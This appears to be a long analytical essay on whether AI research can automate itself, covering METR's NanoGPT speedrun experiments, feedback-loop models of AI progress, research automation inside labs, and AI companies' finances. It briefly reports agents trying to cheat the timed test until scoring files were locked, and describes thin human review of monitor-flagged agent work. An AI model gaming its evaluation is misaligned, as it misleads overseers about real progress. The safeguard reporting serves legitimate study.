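remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find. The amounts spent on humans and agents are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements per unit of spending. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only humans can find.

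The cheapest plan is to pay for agents until another dollar spent on them finds no more than a dollar spent on people. That happens when spending on agents reaches

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, so λ is 0.4, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1. The expression in square brackets is then 0.36/0.06 = 6. The developer should therefore spend the first ln 6 ≈ 1.79 units on agents and the rest on people.

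Spending those 1.79 units on agents finds a third of all the improvements, twice what people would have found for the same money. If the developer then spends another 1.79 units on agents, it gets only 5.6% of the original total, because few easy improvements are left, whereas people would find 10.9%. A better model can find harder improvements, though, and the developer would then do well to switch back to agents for a while.

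Cunningham and Shetty describe a March 2026 run in which an AI agent found easy improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left the agent to speed up the training of a small language model. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Many were adjustments to settings. A success rate of about 3% was good enough because each test took five minutes on one chip.

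Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents on such problems at about a week of professional labour in one part of their note and about a month in another, so their estimate is rough. They also leave people who work with AI out of their model, and they assume that people can't choose to search only the high branches. If people could, they would have less reason to wait for the agents to finish.

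Agents can contribute a lot even when a firm spends little on them. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) shows this using elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when spending rises by 1%. A sensible firm spends until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar, and at that point the elasticity equals spending divided by the value it produces. If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, a firm that spends $10 on agents and $90 on people gets $100 of value from the agents and $180 from the people. Agents then account for 10% of the spending and 36% of the value.

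### What METR found in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human, given equal money, improve a result by the same amount. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human does better on larger ones. The best point for a developer to switch from agents to people can come before the horizon. In the apple example, the horizon is about 5.1 units, but the developer should have switched after 1.79.

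METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by spring 2026. Some of their inventions proved useful elsewhere. For example, developers now train very large models with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's numbers during training. METR classified the first 77 records in April and found AI systems credited on four. None of the four relied on a deep idea, but neither did many recent human records. One AI system discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

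To estimate how much human work goes into progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These had taken 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then raised its estimates because they were too low for the six known records. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

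This could be far off. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and Claude estimated about seven. METR also left out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the average record in the interviews took.

METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record the most, by about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have improved it by about 4%.

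The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two leading models' ideas, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own logs. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He rejected changes that worked only for the contest's exact target, such as stopping as soon as the model reached it.

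Even a timed test needed safeguards. Agents tried to cheat in early versions, so METR put the timer and scoring in files they couldn't edit and checked that each model was untrained when the timer started. METR also discarded runs that began from a 2024 record, because the agents seemed to have memorized what people did next.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The contrast between the older and newer models is more reliable, because changing the estimate of human cost can't turn zero progress into a gain. Experiments took 70% to 90% of the money in most runs, and METR thinks its set-up made agents run too many. It doubts that a thriftier set-up would have led to much more progress. However, agents had already contributed to the starting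 record, so some of the easier gains had already been made. The test also didn't measure how much a person could do with an agent's help.

Newer models have gone further on a related contest, where the aim is to reach the target in fewer training steps rather than less time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 unassisted runs by 18 models. According to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026), each model's score is the share it closed of the gap between a common starting point and the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and Claude Opus 5 54%. Claude Fable 5 closed 82%, reaching the target in 2,726 steps. These figures imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600.

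Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours, so half of its improvement came later. Prime Intellect lists the run at 8.7 days. An agent that had quickly exhausted the easy improvements would have stopped sooner. But the results can't be converted into an expenditure horizon without the cost of the runs and the human work. Closing a gap that people have already closed is also easier than extending their record, particularly if a model remembers any of their solutions.

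If returns from spending on agents stopped diminishing faster than returns from spending on people, there might be no budget at which a developer would do better to hire an engineer for that problem. METR estimates the labour behind the whole speedrun at about $250,000, roughly 75 times the best horizon it measured in July.

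## Whether AI research done by AI removes the need for human effort

An agent that runs out of improvements after spending a few thousand dollars could still eventually make human researchers unnecessary. Developers build the improvements it finds into the next model, which may find more. If each generation helps the next one enough, AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in the number of people working on it. Otherwise, developers will need ever more staff and computing power just to maintain the current pace.

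Cunningham and colleagues built a model to find when acceleration in AI progress would be self-sustaining. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own development and others only to one that needs no human help. They point out that even fully automated research could slow down if the remaining improvements became hard enough to find.

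### Ideas that get harder to find

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it describes the growth of algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles when a developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. By one measure, the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's standard rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In a common version of the Jones model, the improvement in a year is

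ΔA = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, a team that can raise efficiency from 100 to 110 in one year, a gain of 10%, can later raise it from 400 to only 420 in a year, a gain of 5%. The developer would need twice as many researchers to get back to 10%. Economists have found this pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

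AI research done by AI adds a feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%, then the 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.6% through the loop.

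Past discoveries also affect new ones directly. With β at 0.5, this direct effect adds another 0.5%, for a total of 1.1%. Discovery then grows slightly faster than efficiency, so progress accelerates with the same human staff and computing power. If each 1% of capability sped up discovery by only 0.2%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would gradually slow, while a total of exactly 1% would give steady exponential growth.

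Because the elasticities multiply, one low elasticity weakens the whole feedback loop. A lab could release a much more capable model every few months and still gain little from this feedback if its researchers couldn't use the extra ability.

### A first estimate of the loop

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI agents into a single quantity called research effort. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if

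return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, training efficiency tripled each year. Staff numbers at the leading labs and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, a lab needs twice the research effort after efficiency doubles to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

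The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale. Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher, which is an elasticity of about 6.5 on the paper's logarithmic scale. Better algorithms should have a similar effect, since halving the computing power a model needs is much like doubling the computing power available.

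The remaining term is how much more research a lab gets done with a model that scores one point higher. The product exceeds one only if this gain is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if the switch raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues look at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the strength of the loop is

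1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

At that strength, doubling algorithmic efficiency leads to models that raise research effort by about half, whereas effort would have to double for progress to sustain itself. Progress could still be very fast, but it would depend on people continuing to add researchers and chips.

### How much the estimate could change

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. These calculations show why by making small changes to the inputs of the same formula.

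| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.59 |
| Staff became 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.28 |
| Research effort grows ninefold a year, not threefold | 0.29 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. That figure is very likely too high. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain was somewhat lower, because developers often overestimate how much AI helps them. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the gain to research as a whole, because research also needs computing for experiments.

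The growth rates are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting advances throughout the training process. That alone would put the loop above one. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return per unit of effort.

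They also think the gain per point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points could hide a recent jump. If AI had made staff only 1.2 times as productive after the first ten points, each of the last six would have added about 20% to reach the fourfold gain. The loop would then already be above the threshold, even though it averaged 0.59 over the period.

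The speed at which models improve wouldn't settle whether AI research still needs human effort. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model in which improvements reinforce themselves when a product of feedback terms outweighs the growing difficulty of research. In the basic version, more money or computing speeds up progress but doesn't change whether it reinforces itself. A lab could therefore advance very quickly while depending entirely on its budget, or cross the threshold for self-reinforcing progress so gradually that nobody noticed.

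Burtsev also finds that the industry could cross the threshold before any one company does. If one unit of improvement at a lab leads to 0.6 units of further improvement there and 0.5 at a rival that learns from it, the total is 1.1. Each lab would slow down on its own, but if the rival's advances helped the first lab equally, the two together would accelerate. The time needed to build each new model would still limit their pace. With a strength of 1.5 and a new model every six months, the extra progress from an improvement could double no faster than about every ten months, however much research the labs did.

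### What could hold research back

The gain per point could also fall, because research needs things that a better model doesn't supply, such as human judgment. If AI makes 90% of a project ten times as fast and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole project goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast.

Anthropic has already run into this problem, which engineers call Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review then became a bottleneck. Staff working with Claude also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

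Favaro and Clark nevertheless expect gains to compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems. Big new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. A lab whose people did only 5% of the work might move up to 20 times as fast as before. But once AI did the other 95% almost instantly, better models would add very little, so the speed-up would not be self-sustaining unless AI took over the last 5% as well.

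Computing for experiments could limit AI research more than judgment does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Ten times as many automated researchers would have to share the same number of chips. They could use those chips better by predicting which experiments were worth running, but nobody knows how much that would help. A study that tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research was inconclusive.

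Some algorithms also help only when a developer trains very large models. One study found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability depends on whichever is lower, the quality of the algorithms or the computing power available to run them. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers could then keep inventing better algorithms without making models more capable.

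Human incentives may explain part of this pattern. Developers have been buying more computing every year, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that make the most of limited computing. If computing stopped growing, people or AI agents might look for those algorithms instead. This is directed technical change applied to AI research, and it makes past progress a poor guide to what a lab could do with a fixed number of chips.

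### Faster AI research without better AI at work

AI may speed up some parts of AI research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that don't last. If training takes 100 hours, split equally between two stages, and AI makes one stage ten times as fast, the total falls to 55 hours. Eliminating that stage would save only five more. METR's agents fit this pattern, since they largely ran out of improvements to the NanoGPT program after a few thousand dollars of spending.

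Even if AI research keeps accelerating, most jobs might not be affected. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help with the rest of the economy. AI research can accelerate if only the narrow kind improves. Agents can try thousands of variations on a training method because a program can time each one. But a program can't measure whether a hospital's new schedule has made its surgeons' lives easier, and better algorithms may not make up for the lack of data about it.

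They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring rapid advances in software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remained slow. An office worker might notice little change even as AI research moved several times as fast. The labs would then find it harder to pay for their chips from customer revenue.

The two kinds of capability may not stay separate. A narrow system working to raise a test score might discover how to learn a new task from a few examples. Patel's biologist could then teach it to recognise macrophages by correcting it a few times, and nobody would need to build a training process for each laboratory.

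### If AI did all of the research

In a more favourable 2025 estimate published by Forethought, Eth and Davidson found that AI software had probably improved faster than the number of researchers had grown, so the feedback loop could overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. One study of language models suggested that training efficiency doubled every eight months. Based on falling prices, the cost of running a model of the same quality appeared to halve about every four months. The first figure left out improvements made after the main training run, and the second partly reflected cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on six months for both.

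A six-month doubling time means efficiency grows fourfold a year, compared with the threefold growth Cunningham and colleagues assume. Using the higher figure in their formula would raise the loop's strength from 0.59 to only about 0.74, so the faster growth doesn't explain the disagreement. The main difference is that Eth and Davidson consider what happens after AI has replaced every human researcher, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps now.

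Another part of the model by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. They suggest that the response of research effort to capability equals γ × S, where S is the share of research spending used to run AI agents and γ measures how far a better model can substitute for more copies of a weaker one. Older studies imply that γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3.

If agents were the only thing research needed, S would be 1. With the other terms unchanged, the loop's strength would be between about 1 and 2, at or above the threshold. The loop would be weaker in a lab where AI replaced the researchers but most of the money still went on experiments. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If agents took over that third, the loop's strength would be only 0.3 to 0.7. The lab would need no human researchers, but its progress would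 slow without more chips.

These figures leave out gains from reducing the compute needed to run a model, which would let a lab use more agents on the same chips. Eth and Davidson also expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed number of chips could run more experiments. This reply is plausible where small experiments predict the results of large ones, but weaker where researchers can test an idea only by training a model at full scale.

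Full automation would therefore be enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if the agents had enough computing power for their experiments. Whether today's labs are even close to full automation depends on who directs the research and judges the results.

### Who directs research in the labs

Claude already outperforms people at some research tasks once a person has set the goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Favaro and Clark report that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they are better evidence of improvement between models than of speedups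 in real training runs.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

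Choosing what to do next still seems harder. Anthropic asked models what they would have done instead at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025 scored 51%.

But on a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these rates held in general, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor.

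Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much AI contributes to the company's research. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

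Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

The rise in the share of work led by AI is striking, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% with no human time, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff would get about 35% more done. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from the work where people still direct Claude closely.

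Supervision can also involve very little human attention. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Each week, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their work for further review, and people saw about 50 of them. Staff may still choose the company's research goals, but they can't be following most of the work done to reach them.

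OpenAI describes a similar division of work, in which people still set the priorities. It announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. In October, its agents succeeded without help on only 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have a much more independent automated AI researcher by March 2028.

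Research from outside the labs is mixed. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (2025), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with people's. But Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026) found weaknesses in both research taste and carrying out ideas across four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to measure how often agents succeed, but they showed poor research taste, which Anthropic's timed coding exercise couldn't reveal.

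### Whether research is moving twice as fast

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI has made the company's research significantly faster but has not yet produced a sustained doubling of its pace. This is far below the fourfold gain that staff estimated for their own output in March. Reviews, experiments and training runs can make the whole company speed up less than its individual employees do.

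METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 is close to this, though the two seem to conflict. METR attributed 80% of the increase to AI. That share alone would give about 1.8 times the earlier pace, and METR's plausible range included both answers.

Anthropic's surveys can't settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

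### The data that would decide the matter

Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments, data and AI agents. Data on algorithms would show whether efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year. The spending breakdown would help show whether research effort is growing faster than people assume, and how much of that effort a better model can improve. There are no public figures for the share spent on running agents.

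The gain from each new model is the biggest unknown, and a lab could measure it with a randomised trial. It could give half its research teams the new model for a few months and leave the others with the old one. Researchers who didn't know which teams had which model would then judge each team's progress. If the new model scored three points higher on Epoch AI's index, and its teams made 20% more progress with the same computing, the gain would be about 6% per point. The lab would need a gain of nearly 60% to reach the threshold, assuming the estimates for the rest of the loop were right.

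Such a trial would deny half the teams the best tools, and it could miss benefits that appear only when the whole company uses a model. To learn how much computing limits research, a lab could randomly vary how much agent time and computing for experiments each team gets. More easily, it could ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, an unlimited supply of automated researchers wouldn't help much either.

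Labs have a commercial reason to keep such results secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Even with access to that information, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. A trial would be easier to interpret than records the company kept for other purposes. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could check such a trial and publish the percentage gain per point without revealing which research methods produced it.

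## Whether investors and customers will keep paying

AI researchers, whether human or automated, need somebody to buy the chips for their experiments. A large data centre takes years to build, so developers commit to much of their computing before they know what customers will pay for the resulting models. Outside investors provide the money developers don't yet have, in return for a claim on expected profits.

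A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion building a model. Customers pay $15 billion to use it over its lifetime, and serving them costs $9 billion, which leaves $6 billion. Investors then have to add $4 billion to build another model at the same cost, or $24 billion if the next model costs $30 billion. The developer needs investors until the surplus from one model covers the cost of the next.

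### Where the money comes from

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft build much of the computing that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. In January they planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they had raised that to between $720 billion and $740 billion. These totals include some spending on things other than computing, such as Amazon's warehouses.

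These companies can pay for much of this spending out of profits from advertising, software and shopping, but they are also borrowing. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion.

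Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and had to publish its accounts first. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought on short-term deals, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts. Its expenses also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

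Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of the year looks far worse, at $104 billion, but most of it was an accounting loss that didn't use up any cash. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised.

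OpenAI's finances are harder to see because it hasn't listed its shares. Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue.

More recent figures tend to rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus. Interim accounts are usually unaudited. A run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, is the company's own calculation and assumes customers keep spending at the same rate.

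| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's operating loss, 2025 | $20.92 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in a prospectus |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Interim accounts in a prospectus |
| Anthropic's run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company calculation |
| Capital spending by the four big companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
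| Big data-centre companies' cash flow, 2027 | −$163 billion | Bank estimate, relayed by the press |

Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Anthropic will take until 2030 to generate positive free cash flow over a full year. But the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that its cash flow was already positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Both could be right if Anthropic's payments for data centres are about to grow much faster than its revenue.

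Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies including Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD. Amazon already owned nearly 15% of Anthropic, and Google about 13%. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, one of its shareholders.

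If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid for anything. Critics call this circular financing. The developer does get real chips, and customers may come later. If they don't, the developer, the chipmaker and everyone who invested in either will lose money at the same time.

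Investors can influence the pace of Anthropic's work by supplying or withholding money, but they have little say in its direction. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety, whatever the business pressure. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research.

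### Whether revenue can pay for the next model

Cunningham and colleagues include an economic feedback loop in their model of AI progress. More capable AI systems bring in more revenue, which pays for the computing and data that make the next systems more capable. The loop can run through a whole economy or through one company's sales.

As with the research loop, its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. The part that runs through computing for training can accelerate progress by itself if

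response of revenue to capability × response of capability to training compute > 1

If the second response is about 6.5, as in the research loop, revenue would have to rise by about 15% for each extra point on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. If its models gained 16 points in that time, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, revenue rose by about 16% per point on the paper's logarithmic scale, and the loop was almost exactly at the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues treat Anthropic as an outlier, since AI companies' revenue usually grows about threefold a year. At that rate, revenue would rise by only 7% per point, and the loop's strength would be about 0.45.

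Both results are probably too high because they are based on the assumption that better models caused all the growth. Some of it must have come from a larger sales force, more computing to serve customers, and people hearing about Claude from colleagues. A developer may also win customers by being ahead of its rivals. If so, each developer would earn less from a point that all of them gained at once. The model also assumes that investment in computing grows in proportion to revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

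A strong loop can still lose money. The threshold depends on how fast revenue grows as models improve, but a company's costs may exceed its revenue even when revenue is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue from customers nearly covered its operating costs in the third quarter, but the company has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That commitment equals 11 years of revenue at October's run rate, and about $70 billion of it is due within 12 months.

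Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI companies' budgets depend largely on what investors expect and less on current revenue. A new model can therefore increase its developer's budget before it earns anything, and a disappointing one can shrink the budget even if customers keep paying as before. The researchers want data on how a developer's cost of borrowing and selling shares changes when its models improve.

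Investors' expectations were high but unsteady in November 2026. Two days before its listing, Anthropic was proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but it sold 980 million at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Yet Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that investors were beginning to sour on AI stocks and asking whether the industry's enormous investments would pay off soon. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.3% that day.

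### Whether the build-out is slowing down

Epoch AI argued, using spending figures from mid-2025, that growth in computing was likely to slow soon because larger expansions take longer to complete. Developers can rent a small number of chips almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build. An expansion of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait.

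Construction delays matter more when returns are uncertain. An investor who doesn't know whether a thousandfold expansion will be profitable would sensibly fund a tenfold one, see how the products sell, and then decide whether to continue. The longer each step takes to build, the later that decision comes. OpenAI's computing was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer delays, Epoch AI expected that to happen around 2035.

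It also gave reasons the slowdown could be milder. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and better tests of economic usefulness could let investors judge a model before it had earned much revenue.

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht expects fast progress to restrain itself. A developer whose products suddenly become popular has to hire people for marketing, reliability and legal work, and may become less inventive. It also needs more computing power to serve customers, which leaves less for research, because each year's supply is mostly fixed years in advance. And people who see AI take over their work will want politicians to slow it down. These effects grow stronger as AI improves and spreads faster.

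Spending in 2026 doesn't show the slowdown that Epoch AI expected. Companies have also committed money well before seeing returns. 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Alphabet had committed to more than $1 trillion in future purchases and leases at the end of September.

Longer waits are holding back some spending, though. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had forecast. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the shortfall to late deliveries of computing by outside suppliers and said its overall plans hadn't changed. Microsoft expects to receive some of the delayed computing in the first half of 2027. The high price Anthropic pays for short-term computing is another sign that supply can't keep up with demand. Dollar figures may also exaggerate growth in computing, since part of Microsoft's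 planned increase will go to more expensive memory and storage.

The trend will eventually run into a limit. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year from about $730 billion, it would pass $8 trillion in four years, roughly a quarter of current American GDP. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as running out of GDP.

Leicht's prediction about computing fits Anthropic's third quarter fairly well, but the customers who use up computing also help pay for more of it. Leicht accepts that developers will have to deploy their models widely to justify the investment they need. There is less evidence that growth is straining the company itself. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in a year while annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million. Revenue reflects sales,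 though, and a company can keep selling for years after it has stopped inventing much.

The backlash has started but is still small compared with the four companies' spending. The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. It put the value of projects cancelled for this reason over three years at $85 billion, about what the four companies spend in five weeks.

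### What it costs to run an agent

Investors get their money back only if customers find the models worth running. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the hourly cost of AI agents by dividing the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would need to do it. If a task would take a person two hours and the agent uses $20 of computing, the agent costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

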